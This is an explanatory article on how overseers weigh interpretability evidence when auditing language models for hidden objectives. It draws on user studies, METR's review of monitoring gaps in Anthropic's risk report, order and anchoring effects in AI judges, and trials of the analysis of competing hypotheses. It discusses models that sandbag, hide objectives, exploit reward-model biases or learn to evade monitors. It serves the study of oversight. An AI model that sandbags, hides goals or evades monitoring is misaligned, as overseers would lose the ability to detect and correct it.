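A reviewer might learn more by changing the evidence and watching the result. Concept bottleneck models allow this because they first score an input for concepts that people can understand, then use only those scores to make a prediction. A model for diagnosing skin disease might score a photograph for "plaque" and "scale" before predicting whether the condition is malignant. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

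In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each, with help from a model that was correct on 70% of them. Because the participants judged the images rather than the model, the study tests AI-assisted decisions, not oversight. All 12 could move a slider to correct any of the model's concepts, and seven did, in 32 of the 120 cases.

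In the 88 cases where participants left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, about 12 points above its accuracy. Where they changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis only 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that people who only read the concepts trusted the model too much, and that correcting the concepts brought trust closer to the model's accuracy.

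But participants chose when to use the sliders, and they may have done so when a diagnosis already looked wrong. The model made 36 errors across the 120 cases. If 20 of these were among the 32 cases that participants corrected, the model would have been right in 72 of the other 88, which is also 82%. In that case, the high rate of agreement would not show excess trust.

Correcting concepts made no clear difference to the accuracy of the final diagnoses. Participants who used the sliders to correct concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and those who never did were right 78.0% of the time (p = 0.46). Every participant had the model's help, so the experiment can't show how accurate they would have been alone.

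A second study, in which 104 mostly non-expert players made blackjack decisions, included groups that could only read the concepts and groups that saw no concepts. Reading the concepts improved the players' moves, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.042 on a one-tailed test). Using the sliders did not significantly improve their moves further. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them. These 23 agreed with the model more often, but their accuracy rose only if they had the less accurate of two models.

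One reason the sliders helped so little is that the model and the participants weighed the concepts differently. People usually made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's final answers mostly did not improve. An overseer who corrects a feature and sees no change in a model's answer might conclude that the feature doesn't matter, even though the model may be combining features in a way the overseer hasn't considered. Using the sliders also takes effort, and participants in both studies generally used them less as they went on.

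These mixed results fit the meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite. Across 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions on average. The effect can still vary widely between tasks, and internal evidence is likely to help people most when they have no easier way to find the answer. Reference images raised accuracy from chance to 92% when people had no other way to tell what a feature detected. By contrast, dermatologists could examine the skin lesion themselves, and three of Anthropic's four teams could search the training data.

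### Persuading someone who did not run the audit

A manager who has never seen an SAE feature, rather than the omelette reviewer, may have the final say on releasing the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers this kind of reader in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, arguing that internal evidence alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take expensive action, such as withdrawing a model.

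Suppose a tool indicates that a model's proposed action would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident, but human experts can't understand how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this finding would lead to a strong response, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. The same would apply to a deception probe whose score rises whenever researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. Most people would be convinced only if the evidence were based at least partly on behaviour they can understand.

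This is a prediction about people, and the essay does not test it. The sandbagging game offers some support, because even specialists who had built a probe and checked it themselves would not rely on its warning about Cedar. A manager would have less reason to trust it. But the game also shows that behavioural evidence can be persuasive and wrong, since transcripts and prompting experiments convinced the auditors that all three sound models were sandbagging. A company that acted only on evidence everyone could follow would have withdrawn Yew, a harmless copy of a weaker model, and released Cedar.

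Redwood Research makes an exception for internal evidence with fairly direct support from behaviour. If a tool appears to show malicious reasoning, and the malicious parts also predict what the model does, that could be convincing. In the omelette example, a feature about reward-model bias suggests that the model will exploit other biases too, including ones unrelated to food. The reviewer could write down these predictions, test them and show the manager the model's replies. In Anthropic's game, the teams similarly had to list other behaviours with the same cause.

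The predictions need a comparison with sound models, because a long enough search will find bad behaviour in almost any model. Redwood Research similarly warns that if researchers use internal tools to search too hard for inputs that make a model misbehave, they may be able to make any model look misaligned.

Internal evidence could be useful without persuading everyone. It could support one interpretation of behaviour people have already seen, for example that a model sabotaged some research deliberately. Employees who believe a warning could take extra precautions even if others remain unconvinced. A company could also commit in advance to act on certain readings. With the costs used earlier, for example, it could agree to give the omelette reviewer more than two hours whenever the probability of a hidden objective passed 9%. The manager would then have to judge the method before the audit,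 without knowing whether the result would be inconvenient.

One reader of the essay is more hopeful, and suggests in a comment that interpretability researchers should learn to explain a suspicious probe reading well enough for decision-makers to see why it is alarming. Yoo's hybrid packages, which placed internal evidence beside the passage it came from, could be a starting point. An experiment could give managers the same probe result with and without a successful prediction of behaviour, and include some false alarms to test whether the prediction improves their decisions or only makes them more confident.

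### Evidence the reader never sees

People who rely on a published report also depend on its writers' choices about what to leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Anthropic gave METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, an internal version with material omitted from the public one. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

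Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The withheld examples therefore changed their view of the safeguards but did not overturn the conclusion that risk was low. An outside reader could reach the same conclusion by wrongly assuming that the monitoring would catch a dangerous model. That mistake would become more serious as the models grew more capable.

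Suppose, for example, that a public report describes 20 tests of a monitor, which caught the model's misconduct in 18. The report omits ten other tests, described only in the internal report, in which the monitor caught the misconduct just twice. The monitor's failure rate is 10% in the public report but 33% across all 30 tests. A careful reader of the public report would therefore calculate the wrong rate even though their reasoning was sound.

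There can be good reasons to withhold such cases. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, since models might otherwise learn how to avoid the monitor. But the cases that would most help a model evade oversight may also be the most useful for judging that oversight. Claude also reviewed the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude considered one fully redacted incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version of it.

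METR's review is a single case, and nobody can check its accuracy because the true level of risk is unknown. METR also reviewed a written report with many kinds of evidence, not a set of feature labels or probe scores. Internal evidence raises the same problem whenever someone chooses which readings to pass on. The omelette reviewer could give the manager the NLA paragraph about grader bias and leave out 20 paragraphs that mention nothing suspicious, and the manager would have no way to tell.

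METR's later report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows one way to warn readers about missing evidence. It examined a different question, how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they can see which conclusions depend on trusting METR. The omelette reviewer could give a similar warning in one sentence by telling the manager how many NLA paragraphs there were and how many mentioned graders.

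## Does seeing a verdict or an early clue first distort the judgment?

Even if the omelette reviewer passes on every reading, someone has to decide whether the manager first sees the probe's deception score, the reviewer's conclusion or the recipe itself. The order shouldn't affect the reader's judgment, but it often does, for both people and AI systems. The experiments below come from fact-checking, law, medicine, software and intelligence analysis, and none used evidence from inside a model.

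### Four effects of an early clue

| Effect | How it works | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | People start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little | Show a random number first |
| Order effect | The weight of an item depends on what came before it | Give the same items in a different order |
| Confirmation bias | A belief affects what people look for and how they interpret it | Record what they look up after forming a view |
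| Deference to machines | People assume a machine is right and neglect evidence against it | Attribute the same verdict to a machine or a person |

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example of anchoring, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. Their estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. A probe score of 0.62 could lead a reviewer to make the same mistake, because it looks like a probability of 62% when the correct figure for the reviewer is about 17%.

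An early alarm can produce all four effects at once. If a reviewer sees an alarm and then accuses a sound model, the accusation alone isn't enough to tell which effect caused it, and the remedies differ. Hiding the number would prevent anchoring, for example, but a reviewer who has read "the probe flagged this model" may still defer to the probe.

### Three clues in a different order

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, explains how order can matter even when a person reads every item carefully. The person holds a belief *S* between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each clue. In a simple form of the model, a clue of strength *s* changes the belief as follows:

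supporting clue: new S = S + (1 − S) × s

opposing clue: new S = S − S × s.

The full model also includes a person's sensitivity to each kind of clue. Importantly, the size of an adjustment depends on the current belief. An opposing clue lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while a supporting clue raises a weak belief more than a strong one.

Suppose the omelette reviewer starts at 5% and has three clues. Grader bias appears in the NLA text (supporting, strength 0.4), the probe score is above its cut-off (supporting, 0.2), and the model leaves chocolate out of ten other recipes (opposing, 0.5).

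| Order | After the first clue | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA text, probe, other recipes | 43% | 54% | 27% |
| Other recipes, NLA text, probe | 2.5% | 42% | 53% |

The reviewer concludes that the model is probably sound when the other recipes come last, but probably flawed when they come first. This reassuring clue does little at the start because the reviewer has hardly any suspicion for it to remove.

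Under Bayes' rule, the order of the clues doesn't affect the final probability. If three independent clues have likelihood ratios of 8, 2 and 1/4, their product is 4 in any order, and a starting probability of 5% rises to 17%.

The example shows a recency effect, in which later clues count for more. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts this when people update their belief after every item in a short series. When people read a short, simple series and judge only at the end, the model predicts a primacy effect, because the first item sets the starting point and the others adjust it together. Long series also favour early items, because attention fades. So with the same evidence, a reviewer who records a probability after every reading could give too much weight to the later items, while a manager who judges only after reading the finished report could give too much weight to the earlier ones.

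Martha Whitesmith tested for order effects with a more realistic task in a 2016 experiment, published in 2019. Participants assessed a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons that the United States used to support its 2003 invasion. Some used the version of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) taught to Britain's intelligence community. According to *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), ACH did not significantly reduce order effects or confirmation bias.

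This is weak evidence that the technique doesn't change order effects, because the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between groups. Some judgments seemed to show primacy, but the analysis couldn't establish that order was the cause. Whitesmith then compared experiments on intelligence tasks with experiments on other tasks. *Predicting Serial Position Effects* reports no compelling evidence that order affects intelligence analysis differently, which gives some reason to expect similar effects in model audits. The chapter lists the amount of information and reliance on memory among the conditions likely to matter, and both could be a problem for a reviewer who has to remember 20 NLA paragraphs.

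### Checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied human overseers who knew that a model was usually but not always right. The overseers judged the model's answers to difficult questions, not its aims.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer and a probability that it was right, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early chat model, and gave a final probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each participant's four. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

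Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better to accept its direct answers, which were right 75% of the time. Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but this overall difference was not significant. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

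The arguments also made participants move less towards the model's answer. For someone who began at even odds, the average change would lead to a 74% belief in that answer with the arguments and 83% without them. This extra doubt raised the average squared error of the final probabilities by about 14%, because the model was usually right.

In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. The model had switched to the right answer in 20 of these. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions. A model that lied consistently would leave fewer contradictions to find.

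Participants in the second study had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. They gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

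The lists did not help. Participants who had the lists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. In the first of two recruitment waves, those with the lists did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have produced a different result.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The same happened in the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

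Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the study can't rule out that GPT-4 and the websites participants read were both wrong on some questions. In that case, even an unbiased participant would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Separating these explanations would require a large group that did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. The study had only ten such people, who averaged 73% accuracy. Two of them were more accurate than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two others did little better than chance.

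### An alarm before its evidence

Suppose the omelette reviewer's package opens with "possible hidden objective" and then lists 50 feature labels. If overseers behave like the participants in the second study, each label that fits a hidden objective will make them more confident that the model has one, even if the label is just as common in sound models.

The reviewer would also do much worse by deferring to the alarm than those participants did by deferring to GPT-4. GPT-4 was right three times in four, but only 4 of every 23 models the probe flags have a hidden objective. Being given a verdict can also narrow an investigation. AuditBench's agents asked the target model far fewer questions after reading Petri's summaries.

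An alarm can still help reviewers spend their limited time on the cases most likely to need it, and a reviewer who never learns that the probe flagged a model loses real evidence. But it is hard to give reviewers that evidence without also giving them the conclusion.

### A verdict or the grounds for it

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what to show human fact-checkers, using 1,918 sentences from a chat model's answers. An AI rater that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of agreeing verdicts served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several people.

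The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these 280 sentences. The table gives individual raters' accuracy when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
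| Two full cases, for and against the sentence | About the same as no help | About the same as no help |

Only the search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right without harming their judgments when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The AI's verdict alone did not significantly harm raters' judgments, but the verdict with a confidence score did.

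When the company used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and a majority vote of people with the evidence for the rest, accuracy on all the sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and the display that also included reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate overall. A display that suits new reviewers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

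The quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why they did no harm. Readers could also understand a quotation from a website without help. A feature label is harder to check, so showing labels without a verdict might not work as well.

An earlier trial, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, shows that an explanation doesn't necessarily protect people from a bad verdict. In the trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases, with a baseline accuracy of 73%. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heat maps of which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the difference between the two losses could easily be chance. The heat maps could have revealed that the model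 was relying on irrelevant areas, but most clinicians apparently did not use them that way.

People may do better when they can easily open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Every participant saw the verdict and its certainty, and could open two source documents with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research.

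Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but it did affect how much people read. Participants without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for the other groups. Apparently, people can rely on a fluent explanation instead of reading the evidence it summarises.

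Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. The researchers also removed the names of the sources, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible. Overseers could make the same mistake with a probe score that looks precise.

### AI judges and earlier verdicts

An AI overseer often receives a note from an earlier reviewer or a cheaper monitor. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how such notes affect AI judges that score text from 0 to 5. They gave eight models 20 fairly good texts, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and stating its previous score. The score in the note was a random number below the pass mark of 4.

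Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note told them the text had failed earlier. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest average drop, 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, changing the earlier score made almost no difference to the new one. Ordinary anchoring would produce lower new scores when the earlier score was lower, so GPT-4.1 may have responded to the reported failure rather than the score. The note also gave the number of attempts, which could explain part of the drop.

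The effect also appeared in yes-or-no decisions and labels. On messages that people had already classified for compliance, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of an earlier system's mistakes when it judged the messages without seeing that system's label, but only 11% when it saw the wrong label. In a separate set, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reversed about 10% of the judgments it had got right without the label.

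*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an expert's verdict sways AI judges that can check the facts. The study gave four AI judges the full record of another agent's work, along with tools to inspect the results. It then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict, which was always the opposite of the one the judge had given without that sentence.

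The false note led judges to overturn up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had reached their destination, then failed the work anyway because the expert had reported a problem. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. The other two judges more often invented support for the note or stopped investigating too soon.

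The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often, not less, in the cases where they took more steps to investigate, though these may have been the harder cases. Telling a judge that an error was present had much more effect than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". On four of the five sets of tasks, false alarms overturned more correct verdicts than false reassurance did. An AI overseer's package would therefore probably be safer if it opened with "check whether the model favours its grader" rather than "this model favours its grader".

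Evidence on the effects of order alone in language models is more mixed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that listing an answer first made models choose it only 2.1 percentage points more often on average, although order changed one model's answers by as much as 23 points. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 favoured earlier positions fairly consistently, but how strongly it did so varied at least fivefold between test conditions.

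*Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) found the opposite effect in models that can process images or speech, which gave more weight to an image or recording when it came after conflicting text. Telling vision models to trust the image did little to reduce the order effect, which stayed at 89% to 145% of its original size. No single order will therefore suit every AI overseer, and a company would have to test the model it plans to use.

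### Judging first, hearing both sides and shuffling

One remedy is to judge the evidence before seeing any verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced overreliance on AI advice. The timing of that decision seems important. Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave an initial probability, but before doing any research, when most were close to guessing. The omelette reviewer should read the recipe, the replies and the readings, then write down a probability before seeing the tool's or a colleague's conclusion.

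Independent judgments are valuable because disagreement between them is informative. If a reviewer and a tool are each right on 75% of two-answer questions and their errors are independent, they will agree 62.5% of the time and be right in 90% of those cases. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Always following either one gives 75% accuracy overall, but comparing them shows which cases need another look. A reviewer who has already seen the tool's verdict will agree with it more often, and that agreement will be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

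A reviewer who judges before seeing the alarm takes longer, because they have to read everything without knowing where the problem might be. They may also defend a poor first judgment against a good alarm. It is easier to get an independent judgment from AI overseers, because a company can run one copy with the alarm and another without it.

Telling an AI overseer to ignore earlier verdicts is even easier, but less reliable. In Brown and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning reduced the share of correct verdicts that the judge changed to wrong ones from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the judge corrected from 30% to 12%. If the note always contradicts the judge's first verdict, as it did in these tests, the warning improves accuracy only if the judge is right more than about 58% of the time without the note. In Kapetanovic and colleagues'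 experiments, a similar warning protected GPT-4.1's accuracy on the compliance messages but did not reduce the drop in scores on the one text they tested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger.

A second remedy is to present both sides. This helped Recchia and colleagues' participants when the model was wrong, but it made their probability estimates less accurate overall. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw two opposing cases did no better or worse than raters who had no help. Presenting both sides also requires someone to write a persuasive case for the wrong side, and two cases of equal length may suggest that both are equally likely. The omelette reviewer should therefore see the case for a hidden objective beside the 5% base rate.

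Randomising the order is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't correct any individual judgment. In the worked example, the six possible orders of the three clues lead to final beliefs between 27% and 53%, with an average of 41%. A reviewer who receives one random order could end up anywhere in that range. Randomisation is more useful when several reviewers, or several runs of an AI overseer, judge the same case in different orders. Their average no longer depends on one person's choice of order, and a wide spread suggests that order affected the result. However, repeating the review multiplies the work, and some items can't be reordered, since a reading from one token makes little sense to someone who hasn't seen the reply it came from.

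## Does sorting the evidence against rival hypotheses help?

In controlled trials, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has mostly failed to make people's judgments more accurate or less biased. ACH makes the reader compare every item of evidence with several explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed it to keep people from settling on one explanation early and then continuing to find support for it, as an overseer may do. American and British intelligence handbooks recommend the method. The trial participants were all people, and none was judging an AI model.

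### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they find some. The trouble is that the same evidence often fits other answers. Few people can keep several hypotheses in mind and check each new fact against all of them, so Heuer had analysts do it on paper:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
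2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that should have appeared but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove items that don't help to separate them.
5. Work down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
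6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Step 5 goes against most people's instincts. Heuer justified it by arguing that consistent evidence can never prove a hypothesis, because it may fit others too, while a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject one. He said that counting inconsistencies gives only a rough ranking, and insisted that analysts make the decision themselves rather than read it off the matrix.

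He also warned against dropping a hypothesis just because no evidence supports it yet. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, but India then tested them. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected a lack of evidence. Overseers should likewise expect a lack of evidence if a model has been trained to conceal its objective.

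### A matrix for the omelette

Suppose the omelette reviewer considers four explanations. The model may have a hidden objective. It may be playing a role, such as an eccentric chef. It may be repeating patterns from its training data, which could include both odd recipes and articles about reward models. Or it may have made an ordinary mistake, in which case the alarming readings are tool noise.

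Each percentage in the table is the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true. The reviewer might mark an item C for "consistent" or I for "inconsistent". The figures are invented, but the 5% base rate and the error rates of the probe and the SAE label match the earlier examples.

| | Hidden objective | Playing a role | Echo of training data | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% |
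| Chocolate in the omelette | C, 100% | C, 100% | C, 100% | C, 100% |
| SAE label "evaluation and scoring" | C, 90% | C, 85% | C, 85% | C, 85% |
| Probe score above 0.6 | C, 80% | C, 50% | I, 20% | C, 15% |
| NLA text mentions grader bias | C, 40% | I, 5% | C, 20% | C, 5% |
| No chocolate in ten other recipes | I, 20% | C, 80% | C, 50% | C, 90% |

All four hypotheses are attempts to explain the omelette, so it can't help the reviewer choose between them. The SAE label barely helps either, and under step 4 the reviewer would delete both. The probe score favours a hidden objective over an echo or noise, and the NLA text counts heavily against role-play and noise. Only the ten other recipes count against a hidden objective.

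ACH's count favours tool noise, which has no items against it, while the other three hypotheses have one each. Bayes' rule gives a different answer. If the items are independent under each hypothesis,

P(H | evidence) = P(H) × P(E₁ | H) × … × P(E₅ | H) / total,

where the total is the sum of the same product over all four hypotheses. For a hidden objective, the product is 0.05 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0029, and the total is 0.0123.

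| | Hidden objective | Playing a role | Echo of training data | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items against, if I means "the hypothesis can't explain this" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Items against, if I means "less than 25% likely" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability from Bayes' rule | 23% | 14% | 35% | 28% |

The two counts disagree because "consistent" has more than one meaning. Noise can explain any reading, so the reviewer marked the high probe score as consistent with noise, although noise would produce such a score only 15% of the time. When the reviewer instead marks an item as inconsistent with any hypothesis that gives it a probability below 25%, tool noise falls from first place to joint last. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, criticise ACH for leaving this central term undefined.

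A count also leaves out base rates. The five items alone support a hidden objective more than three times as strongly as an echo of training data. The echo ends up more likely only because it was five times as likely to begin with.

Finally, ACH's scoring ignores the evidence that supports a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which a hypothesis with four strongly supporting items and one strongly opposing item loses to a hypothesis with one weak item on each side. They attribute this rule to a misuse of Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but few single observations can refute a claim about a particular case. For example, a model with a hidden objective would still leave chocolate out of the ten other recipes 20% of the time, so its absence doesn't rule out the hidden objective.

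Heuer allowed analysts to write in each cell the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true. A reviewer who did this would only need to add the base rates and account for items that repeat one another.

Step 6 is useful with either method. Without the probe score, the probability of a hidden objective falls from 23% to 7%, and without the NLA text it falls to 5.5%. Both are below the 9% at which the reviewer should flag a model, so the probe score and the NLA text are the two readings to check again.

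### Trials of the method

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an early trial, which the team later published with Paul Lehner as first author. They asked 24 employees of a research company to explain the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among three hypotheses after each round. Half learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The other half rated the evidence only at the end.

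Participants rarely mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour, but they gave more weight to evidence for hypotheses they already believed. Among those with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation between confidence in a hypothesis and later ratings of evidence for it was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced participants, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH also had no detectable effect on how strongly people held to the hypothesis they first favoured. The benefit for novices is the most encouraging result for ACH in any of these trials, but it comes from comparing a group of seven people with a group of five.

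A larger trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were trained in ACH for half a day and then had to use it, while the rest could work as they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues, such as his age and the languages he spoke. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives the tribes probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel studied their written work in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019).

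| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The four probabilities should add up to 100%, so both groups' estimates were incoherent, and the ACH group's were more so. The differences in error and in the totals could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.13), but there is no sign that ACH helped. It is much clearer that the ACH group used base rates less, as one would expect, since the method doesn't include them.

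ACH did make analysts much better at rating the usefulness of each clue. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the clues' true value, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But within the ACH group, those who rated the clues better were no more accurate in their final probabilities. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working through one clue at a time helps people see what each clue is worth, but that ACH then gives them a poor rule for combining the clues.

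Defenders could reply that the trial did not test ACH as Heuer designed it. Of the 25 analysts who took the short training course, only five counted contrary evidence alone, and 19 combined it with supporting evidence. Fourteen of the untrained analysts also drew a matrix in the ACH layout without being told to, so they were already doing part of what the course teaches.

Applying the method more strictly might not have helped. If an analyst had marked every clue with a probability below 50% as inconsistent, the count would have tied three tribes, including the least probable, and ranked the second most probable last.

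Real evidence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with doubtful sources. In each case, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They used a background check in which one answer was rated "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants with official reliability grades. There was no correct answer, so the researchers tested whether each participant's judgments were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of phrases such as "likely".

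ACH did not improve performance on any test of coherence. Both groups adjusted their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required, and the ACH group also treated evidence that supported both hypotheses equally as if it favoured one. A specific claim from an NLA with no known error rate is much like a report from an informant whose reliability nobody can judge.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users counted two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. This is a particular concern for model audits, because a matrix would list overlapping readings from different tools in separate rows.

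Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught 191 law students either ACH or general facts about bias. The students read about a suspect and chose six of 24 questions to ask. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias towards guilt for ACH to reduce. Most of the ACH group also didn't use the method properly. Only about a third reported using the matrix, and they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100 on average.

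### Hypotheses in rows or columns

All of these trials tested several parts of ACH at once. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested the layout alone. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, with every item already marked as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. Some participants saw the standard ACH matrix, with hypotheses in columns. Others saw a matrix with hypotheses in rows, and others read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

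The researchers chose the marks so that each participant's answer would reveal how they had used the evidence. Strong marks counted double.

| | Points in favour | Points against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Hypothesis B | 6 | 4 | +2 |

People who looked only at supporting evidence would choose A, while those who looked at contrary evidence, or at both kinds, would choose B. The researchers treated a choice of A as a sign of confirmation bias, and participants' descriptions of their reasoning mostly supported this interpretation.

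| Layout | Chose A |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses in columns (standard ACH) | 62% |
| Hypotheses in rows | 39% |
| Text | 67% |

Most people avoided the bias when the hypotheses were in rows, but with the standard layout, which puts them in columns, people did little better than with plain text. Dhami and colleagues suggest that people read more easily along a line than down a column, and that a row lets them finish with one hypothesis before starting on the next. In the standard layout, they have to keep track of both hypotheses as they move through the evidence.

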